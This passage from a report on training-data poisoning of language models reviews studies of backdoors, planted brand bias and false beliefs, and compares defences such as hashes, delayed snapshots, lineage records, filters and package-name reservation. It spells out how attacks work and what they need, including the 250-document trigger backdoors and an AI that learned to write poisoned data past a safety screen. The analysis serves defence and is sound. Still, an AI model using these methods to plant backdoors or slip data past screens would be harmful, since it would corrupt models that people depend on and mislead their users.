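Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, a step the 0.13% doesn't account for. To test its effect, Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini paraphrase each page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

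| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Substance of a harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Odd trigger phrase next to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger phrase | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question | 1.0% |

When a model rewrites text, it removes most odd strings but leaves most plausible falsehoods in place. A backdoor usually depends on an exact phrase, which the model removes because it looks like a typing error in ordinary prose. A claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault keeps its meaning when reworded, and the model's task is to rephrase the text, not to check it. The exact percentages might change with another model or instruction.

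### What the planted claims did to models

Graf and colleagues used plausible claims to test the effect on models, because these survive best. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. They then trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, with the planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

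For each test question, the team compared the probabilities a model gave to two versions of an answer, one favouring the attacker's brand and the other with the names swapped. The score is the share of cases in which the attacker's version had the higher probability. An unbiased model would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

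| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted, base model | 0.1% planted, base model | 0.001% planted, after instruction tuning | 0.1% planted, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

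With 0.1% of the text planted, all the base models shifted by about the same amount. With 0.001%, the larger models shifted more than the smaller ones, which is worrying because commercial models are far larger than any of these.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift, even though the tuning examples didn't mention the planted claims. At the 0.1% level, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues used the same tuning examples for every size, so differences in the examples don't explain why the larger models lost more of it.

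It isn't clear that the largest model kept any bias. After tuning, its shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three levels of planted text, even though the highest level was a hundred times the lowest. If the planted claims had caused the shift, it would probably have grown with the amount of planted text. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a shift this small could easily be chance.

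The figures in the table also come from planted text laid out as a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, which developers could easily filter out. The team repeated the 0.1% test without the labels, to make the text look more like a comment a person might post. The base models shifted almost as much as before, but after tuning the largest model's shift was −0.3 points, so the team found no lasting effect at that size.

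The test also measures which of two prepared answers a model prefers, and that preference could shift without the model recommending Citroën more often in conversation. The paper doesn't calculate how many surviving comments would make up even 0.001% of a training set with trillions of tokens. It would take far more than 250 short comments, so the estimate of 100,000 to 1 million pages doesn't apply to this kind of influence.

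### Earlier evidence that poisoning can outlast tuning

The main earlier result is more pessimistic. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then tuned the models in two rounds, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They tried four attacks:

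| Intended effect | Needs a trigger phrase | Measurable after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the text the model was given, which may be private | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |

A false belief could affect the most people, because it needs no trigger and any user who asks about the subject may get the wrong answer. The tests covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and the tuned models leaned towards the planted side in both groups. One model with 7 billion parameters generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both states to match.

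Ordinary safety training stopped the models from complying with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had planted after pretraining. They also warn that their own models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour. The poisoning still had an unintended effect, as the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

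Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after tuning, so a bias could persist even if tuning made it much weaker. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Graf and colleagues. The two teams also used different tuning examples and numbers of comparisons, and either difference could affect how much bias remains.

An attacker may also find it hard to poison 0.1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues argued that this was practical partly because Wikipedia then made up 4.3% of OLMo's training data, but Wikipedia's share of newer datasets is much smaller. They tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack, which still worked after tuning when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

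The effect of model size is unsettled. In the brand experiment, larger models kept less of the bias after tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data and remain in the deployed agent, but in their experiment the backdoor became stronger with size in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

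### What 250 documents did

Most of these experiments fix the poisoned share of the training data. Big models train on more text, so attacks on them seem to need much more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered the poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

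The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the phrase and ended in random tokens. The team measured success by how much the phrase increased the perplexity of the model's output, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

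The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The backdoor tended to appear after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size.

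The team found much the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The pattern also held in later training, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples in that training from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the trigger's success rate.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but by varying amounts, and they don't claim to know why. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic instruction tuning. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says in its summary that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

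Anthropic also argues that getting any text into the training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Inclusion probability measures this difficulty. But 250 surviving comments might not plant the same backdoor. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, many times the length of a comment, and were largely gibberish, which a filter or a rewriting step is more likely to remove than a plausible comment.

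### Why the count does not carry over to beliefs

A backdoor's trigger is usually a phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text. The model can therefore learn what follows the phrase almost entirely from the poisoned documents, and clean documents don't contradict them, however many there are. This probably explains why adding clean text made so little difference.

Beliefs are different, because for a well-covered subject, the planted pages' share of the text about that subject should matter more than their number. If someone planted 250 pages saying that Marseille is the capital of France, the training set would also contain a huge number of pages that name Paris, and a larger training set would contain even more. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this reasoning, since it found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly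 predicts whether the model can recall it.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this more directly in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained existing models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, varying the share of false statements.

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that matched the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
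| 90% or 100% | Over 55% |

Even when half of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer at most about a third of the time. This doesn't match the paper's abstract, according to which over 55% of answers flipped whenever between 50% and 100% of the statements were false. The false statements probably had less effect because the models had already learned the correct answers in pretraining. However, the further training consisted entirely of statements about these facts, so it was far more concentrated than anything an attacker could arrange on the open web.

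True statements may also have a small advantage when the evidence is evenly split. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a random wrong one. A model with 86 million parameters preferred the right answer 59.0% of the time, although much smaller models did no better than chance. Random errors differ from one another, so a model can't learn a general rule from them. But a coordinated campaign repeats the same error, and according to the paper, the advantage might disappear when errors are internally consistent.

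*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* reports that replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens with medical falsehoods made models more likely to spread medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%, with no change in scores on standard language tests. The effect is modest, and the falsehoods could have made up much more than 0.001% of the training text on the medical subjects they covered.

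Adding clean text doesn't always protect a model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments on small models in which adding clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones strengthened the poison. General instruction examples didn't have this effect. The training in these experiments took place after pretraining, on small datasets, so they don't show that the effect occurs in pretraining, but they are a reason not to assume that a larger training set will dilute every attack.

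False claims about obscure subjects are probably harder to plant than a backdoor but easier than a false claim about the capital of France. If nobody else has written about the Nosuch reader, no other pages contradict a planted one, and fairly few documents might be enough. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about languages with little text online. None of these experiments measured how many documents it takes to teach a model an invented name or an obscure false claim, so neither the 250-document result nor the brand results show how vulnerable models are in a data void.

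## Which provenance and filtering defences stop which attack

A defence that stops one of these attacks may do nothing against another, because different defences check different things: whether a file has changed, who controls its source, or what the text looks like. Several of the attacks don't involve a training set, so handling training data carefully would not prevent them.

Official advice concentrates on the data. In May 2025 six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, mainly for organisations that use AI. The US agency CISA announced it in *AI Data Security*, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the full text. The guidance draws on *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. NIST sorts poisoning by the attacker's aim, such as making a model worse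 in general, changing its answers on one subject or planting a backdoor. Sorting by aim helps describe the harm, but the choice of defence depends more on how the content got into the training data.

### Content hashes

If a stranger buys the domain behind the "Nosuch recorder" photo and replaces the photo with a picture of a cat, a user who checks the dataset's published hashes will discard the new file because its hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues consider this check complete protection against split-view poisoning, provided that the dataset's maker is honest and the user runs it.

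The hashes take little computing power, but the check discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions 3M images, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who enforced the check would keep only a third of the dataset. The other 1.8 million online images had changed, but most of the changes were probably harmless, since cropping an image, resizing it or saving it in a new format also changes its hash.

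Perceptual hashes stay the same when an image changes slightly, so they would save many of these images. Carlini and colleagues reject them because an attacker can alter a malicious image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

The agencies recommend hashes too, and they want dataset makers to download the files again periodically and review, flag or remove any that have changed. This would save users some work and let makers approve harmless changes. But one of the smaller datasets has 1.8 million changed images, which is far too many for people to inspect.

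Most of the large image lists now include hashes, but there seem to be no public figures on how many users check them. Even users who do can detect only changes made after the hashes were computed. LAION-400M got its hashes after the 2022 study, and nobody had kept its original images, so the hashes presumably come from a later download. If so, any picture replaced before that download would still pass the check.

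For the same reason, a hash can't protect against a page that was already false when the crawler first collected it, such as a Pravda article or a page with a planted comment.

### Random or delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect Wikipedia's copies from edits made just before a snapshot. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a long period, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article's turn will come. They put the average time to detect vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If copying took 24 hours, the share of articles protected would be about

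1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

A bad edit that lasts 2.5 hours has roughly a one in ten chance of being there when the copy is made. The estimate assumes that the attacker can't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. It also uses the average reversion time, and some reversions take far longer.

The second way is to make the copy, hold it back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. A copy held for a day would contain about a fifth as many bad edits as one held for five minutes. A day's delay hardly matters to a developer whose training data is already months old. But Wikimedia would have to decide which editors to trust, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

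Neither method works if nobody notices the edit. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to prefer quiet articles and languages with few moderators, and a subtle falsehood might survive any practical delay.

Wikimedia doesn't appear to have adopted either method. The agencies recommend both and advise users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but they don't name anyone who verifies them. Their description of the risk predates Wikimedia's move to monthly copies, and they misread the 6.5% estimate as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison.

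Developers could get some of the benefit without Wikimedia's help by comparing the snapshot with the live articles a week later and dropping any sentence that editors had since removed.

### Domain ownership and age

Public registration records usually show when a domain's current registration began. If that was after a dataset's makers first saw the page, the domain probably lapsed and someone registered it again.

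None of the image datasets described earlier appears to publish these dates with its addresses. Adding them would take time, since LAION-400M alone covers 5.6 million domains and registries limit how many records one person can look up. The records are also incomplete. Many omit the owner's name for privacy, and a domain that changes hands without lapsing usually keeps its old date.

Registration dates would be most useful combined with hashes. A changed image is probably a harmless resize if its domain has had the same registration since 2015, but it is suspicious if somebody registered the domain last month. A user who discarded changed images only from recently registered domains might keep many of the 1.8 million changed images, but would miss a replacement on a hacked site or on a domain that was sold privately.

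A new domain is also a useful warning sign when a model gives a user a web address, since the fake Solana interface and the fake postal marketplace both used new domains. But a rule against new domains would block legitimate new businesses too, and it would eventually have let through the long-running fake UAE bank site.

### Signed datasets and lineage records

A digital signature on a dataset proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. A lineage record lists where each item came from and what happened to it before it entered the training set. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed database where people can add entries but can't change old ones. Whoever changes an item signs the change, and the new version, such as a cropped image, gets its own entry. The developer verifies the database before each training run and stops the run if the check fails.

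Signing a dataset protects against an employee or a hacker who tampers with the data after the company has collected it. The attackers in this report's cases didn't need to do that, because the company's own software collected their content from the web, and a signature is still valid if the dataset contained a planted comment when it was signed.

The same is true of content credentials, signed labels that record a picture's origin and later edits. According to the guidance, such a label can't show whether the content is true.

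Lineage records become useful once somebody has identified a bad source. If researchers exposed a network of fake news sites, a developer with good records could find every document from those sites, see which models had been trained on them and leave them out of the next model's training data. Without records, the developer would have to search whatever copies of the data still existed.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, which would let users confirm that they had all received the same list. They model it on the public logs of website security certificates, which make it hard to issue a false certificate unnoticed.

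Outsiders cannot easily tell how many leading developers keep such records. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe data auditing as a combination of filters and traceable records. They consider it seriously underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for it without government involvement. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) urges developers and users to "Know Your Supplier" and to apply existing security practices to data before inventing new ones.

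The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate would offer limited protection, because it covers only known compromises and most of the attacks in question depend on going unnoticed.

### Source blocklists and crawl audits

A blocklist takes the least computation of these defences, since it needs only one lookup per domain. Olmo's and TildeOpen's developers both use one.

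Blocklists always lag behind new phishing and scam sites, but developers who work from stored crawls can apply this year's list to pages collected years ago.

A more serious weakness is that sites copy text from each other. Most of the Chinese state media that Waight and colleagues found in a training set had come through other websites, so blocking the official sites would have left most of it in place. A developer can find the copies by searching for the text itself, but this requires samples of the propaganda and will also turn up honest articles that quote it at length.

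Developers also have to decide what counts as poison. A model trained without any Russian state media would be worse at explaining what the Kremlin claims. Carlini and colleagues concede that any decision about which domains to trust is ad hoc.

They raise the possibility of relying on agreement instead, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The agencies turned this into a recommendation for crawled data. The rule would make a single bought domain nearly useless to an attacker, but it would favour an operation like Pravda, which seems to exist to repeat the same claims on as many sites as possible. More than ten articles about CCTV's invented wristband also appeared to confirm one another. And the rule would discard true information that only one person has published, such as the hobbyist's page on Nosuch files.

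The agencies advise organisations that can't do the necessary checking not to use crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists. Few developers of language models are likely to follow that advice, since most of their data comes from the web.

In a crawl audit, researchers search the stored pages for a source they already suspect, as DFRLab did with Pravda, so they won't find a source that nobody has thought to look for. Common Crawl's public index makes the search fairly easy, and a developer could repeat it on its own filtered data, which outsiders usually can't see.

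### Quality filters and removal of duplicates

Nearly every developer already filters training text for quality, which protects against poisoning as a side effect. In tests by Graf and colleagues, the filters kept out most of the planted comments, but only because they rejected most of the pages that contained them.

Removing duplicates is more useful against mass publication, although it misses translations and reworded versions. Having a model rewrite the text works against trigger phrases but not against plausible false claims.

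The agencies recommend anomaly detection, which removes statistically unusual examples. This might well catch the backdoor documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, because they ended in random tokens. But a statistical test couldn't detect anything unusual in a sentence claiming that Citroën makes better cars than Renault.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poison, but only when there are few poisoned examples. Given the later results of Souly and colleagues, this is unlikely to work against backdoors, but it makes more sense for false beliefs.

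Stricter filters also have drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues quote Birhane and colleagues' warning that filtering without attention to context is likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

Two studies also provide evidence that screening can fail against carefully made data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) let an AI model practise against a safety screen. Given enough attempts, it wrote training data that passed the screen and still made a small research model misbehave. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) also conclude that inspecting the data isn't enough against a sophisticated attacker, and recommend examining the trained model too. In both studies the researchers supplied the training data directly, which someone posting on the web can't do, so the results show the limits of screening but not how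 likely such an attack is.

These results complicate the agencies' hope that developers will publish evidence of how well their filters work. Test results would help customers, but a full description of a filter would also let attackers practise against it. In the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, spies first work out how a company's filters operate. An outside auditor could avoid this problem by testing the filters in private.

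### Registry measures

Package registries can stop slopsquatting more directly than AI companies can, because they control who gets a name. If PyPI reserved a name that models often invent, nobody could use it for malware, even if models kept recommending it. Reserving even a short list of these names could block many of the mistakes, because the models in Churilov's study kept inventing the same ones.

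Reserving a name takes almost no work, but somebody has to keep the list up to date as models change, and an honest developer might want one of the names. Reservation also wouldn't help with the thousands of rarer names.

A malicious package can be removed only after someone has recognised the malware, and by then the first victims may have installed it. Models also keep recommending removed packages, so npm's practice of replacing the package with its own placeholder of the same name is safer than deleting it.

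Some installation tools can refuse new releases until they reach a minimum age. The JavaScript tool pnpm, for example, has let users set one since September 2025. This gives security companies time to find malware before users install it. It also delays legitimate updates, including urgent security fixes, unless the user makes an exception. The delay doesn't protect against a malicious package that stays undiscovered beyond the minimum age.

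Nobody reserves domains in the same way, but companies can buy the most likely ones. A bank could easily afford every name on Unit 42's watchlist for a typical brand, though its list would never be complete.

### Checks after the model has answered

The simplest check on a package name is to look it up in the registry, which catches an invented name until an attacker registers it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tries to close this gap by also considering how old a package is and whether its record names an author. Its software gives a probability that something is wrong, so a company can block the worst cases and send doubtful ones to a person.

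They collected 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. About two-thirds came from a standard set of realistic programming tasks, and no model invented a package in any of those. Churilov's five models invented packages in 2% to 3% of answers, probably because their tasks were different. All 244 answers with a missing package came from the other 100 prompts, which asked for obscure or non-existent libraries by name.

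The additional data produced ten new warnings, all about two real packages. One was two months old, the other was five months old, and neither record named an author. Neither package was listed in a public database of known malicious packages. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is harmful. Their software estimated the probability at only about 30%, which would send the packages for review without blocking them.

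The warnings lowered the share of the detector's flags counted as correct from 95.6% to 91.5%. But the test counted every registered package as legitimate, so all ten new warnings were errors by definition, and the test can't show whether they were useful. It also provides little evidence about invented names, because the prompts had named both packages and the models followed the request.

Still, the approach is sensible, because a lookup doesn't flag new registrations. The approach works best when a person reviews the doubtful cases. An agent that installs packages on its own would have to refuse every such case or ask someone. The method also misses old packages that are the wrong ones, such as the 2012 table formatter that shares its name with a PDF tool, and it doesn't check a genuine package's dependencies.

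A blocklist easily catches known scam addresses, but the guardrails and the search-based check in the *Scam2Prompt* tests missed many malicious ones. To reach a bank's login page, a customer can use the address printed on a bank card or statement, which doesn't depend on the model or the web.

### Tracing an answer back to training text

If a model gives a suspicious answer, it would help to know whether the answer came from a particular document. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's Olmo models for long passages that match an answer word for word. This is possible because the institute publishes the data. Companies that keep their data secret could build a similar tool for themselves, but outsiders couldn't check the results.

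A match proves that the text was in the training set, but the model might have given the same answer without that document. If there is no match, the training data could still be the source, because a model can learn a claim and express it in other words. For a short name like the Nosuch reader, searching the training data could show whether the name was there at all. If it wasn't, the model must have invented it or found it through live search.

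Tracing could settle some disputed cases. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that the text let users get past the model's safeguards. If so, this would be a rare example of someone deliberately planting text that reached a commercial model. But DeepSeek hasn't released R1's training data, so outsiders can't search it for the text and can only observe how the model behaves.

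### Whether removing poison requires retraining

Graf and colleagues warned that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch. The alternative is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget.

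However, a developer may not need to remove every trace. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, further training removed most of one model's invented package names, and in experiments by Graf and colleagues, ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the brand bias. If the developer knows which false claim or bad name to remove, training against it will probably take much less compute than retraining from scratch, and may be good enough.

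Undiscovered problems are hard to fix. A developer can't train against a backdoor without some idea of what it does, and a model that behaves well in tests may still react to an unknown trigger.

Retraining on the same data doesn't solve this either, because the new model will learn the same thing. The developer has to identify the planted text first, and lineage records would be worth keeping for this purpose. If the records also showed when the text first appeared in training, the developer could restart from a version of the model saved before that point instead of from scratch.

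### Attacks and defences compared

In the tables below, "stops" means the attack fails if people use the defence properly, and "helps" means the defence makes the attack harder, rarer or easier to clean up. The first table covers attacks that work through a training set.

| Defence | Mass-published propaganda | Replaced images on expired domains | Wikipedia edits before a snapshot | Planted comments |
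|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Misses: false from the start | Stops: the file no longer matches | Misses: the copy already includes the edit | Misses: present when crawled |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Misses: the pages stay online | Misses: the new owner keeps control | Helps: editors undo more edits in time | Misses: nobody reviews a whole crawl |
| Domain ownership and age | Misses: no change of owner | Helps: reveals a new registration | Misses: the site is genuine | Misses: the site is genuine |
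| Signatures and lineage | Helps: finds a known network's pages | Helps: shows when the file arrived | Helps: identifies the snapshot | Helps: identifies the page |
| Blocklists and crawl audits | Helps: removes known sites, not copies | Helps: removes domains known to be bad | Misses: nobody would block Wikipedia | Misses: the host site is honest |
| Filters and deduplication | Helps: removes identical copies | Helps: can catch pictures that don't fit their captions | Misses: the article looks normal | Helps: removes most host pages |
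| Tracing | Helps: finds copied passages | Misses: searches text only | Helps: finds the sentence if quoted | Helps: finds the comment if quoted |

The second table covers attacks on people who use a model now. Hashes, snapshots, signatures, training filters and tracing all miss these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to change a training set.

| Defence | Invented package names | Invented domains | Fake documentation found by live search |
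|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved names and defensive purchases | Helps: stops the names on the list | Helps: stops the domains a company buys | Misses: the attacker can use any domain |
| Removal | Helps: protects later users | Helps: protects later users | Helps: copies may stay on other sites |
| Waiting periods and age checks | Helps: delays new packages | Helps: flags new domains | Helps: flags new domains |
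| Checking that the name exists | Misses: the attacker has registered it | Misses: the attacker has registered it | Misses: the service is online |
| Blocklists | Helps: known malware only | Helps: known scams only | Helps: known scams only |

### What public disclosure would reveal

Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose AI models in the European Union have had to publish a summary of the training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Companies with older models have until August 2027, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU began enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026 and can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

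The Commission designed the form mainly for people with legal rights in the data, such as authors, and it is much less detailed than a lineage record. Companies choose one of three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If they crawl the web themselves, they name their crawlers, give the collection dates and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

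Compliance has been poor so far. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other providers. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, got an A for transparency, while a Microsoft document that resembled the form but wasn't labelled as a summary got a D. The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so the summary for a model trained on poisoned data could still get an A.

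By August the large companies had begun to publish their summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the typical grade for transparency was a C. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most providers that used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl didn't specify the version.

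California has had a similar law since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's statement under it as a list of broad categories, such as public internet sources, licensed data and synthetic data. Orr argues that even a full list of contents would leave out how companies' crawlers find pages and which pages they collect first. Those choices determine which of an attacker's planted pages have a chance of entering the training data.

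Even perfect compliance with the European form would expose few of the cases described earlier. Slopsquatting and phantom squatting work without planting anything in training data. The Solana theft and the wristband test probably worked through live search, and the Commission doesn't require companies to disclose material that a model only looks up while answering. A list of domains might include a blog with a planted comment, but nobody could tell from the blog's name that the comment was there.

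For the expired-domain attack, a company would have to name LAION's list if it was a large enough part of the data, but would not have to say when it downloaded the images or whether it checked the hashes. Wikipedia may not be named, because its share of a collection like Dolma 3 is far below the 3% threshold.

The Pravda network is the exception. Most websites are small, so a site with tens of thousands of pages would probably be among the top 10% of domains in a company's own crawl. The form covers domains whose content the company used for training, so a listing on it would be better evidence than DFRLab could get from an unfiltered crawl. But this works only for companies that crawl the web themselves, because a company that takes the same pages from Common Crawl has to name only the dataset.

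In that case, the most useful detail would be which Common Crawl crawls the company used. Common Crawl's holdings from Pravda's English site grew enormously within a year, so the number of those pages a company started with depends on the crawls it used, and anyone who knew which ones could look it up. The company could publish this in one line and reveal little about how it builds its models.
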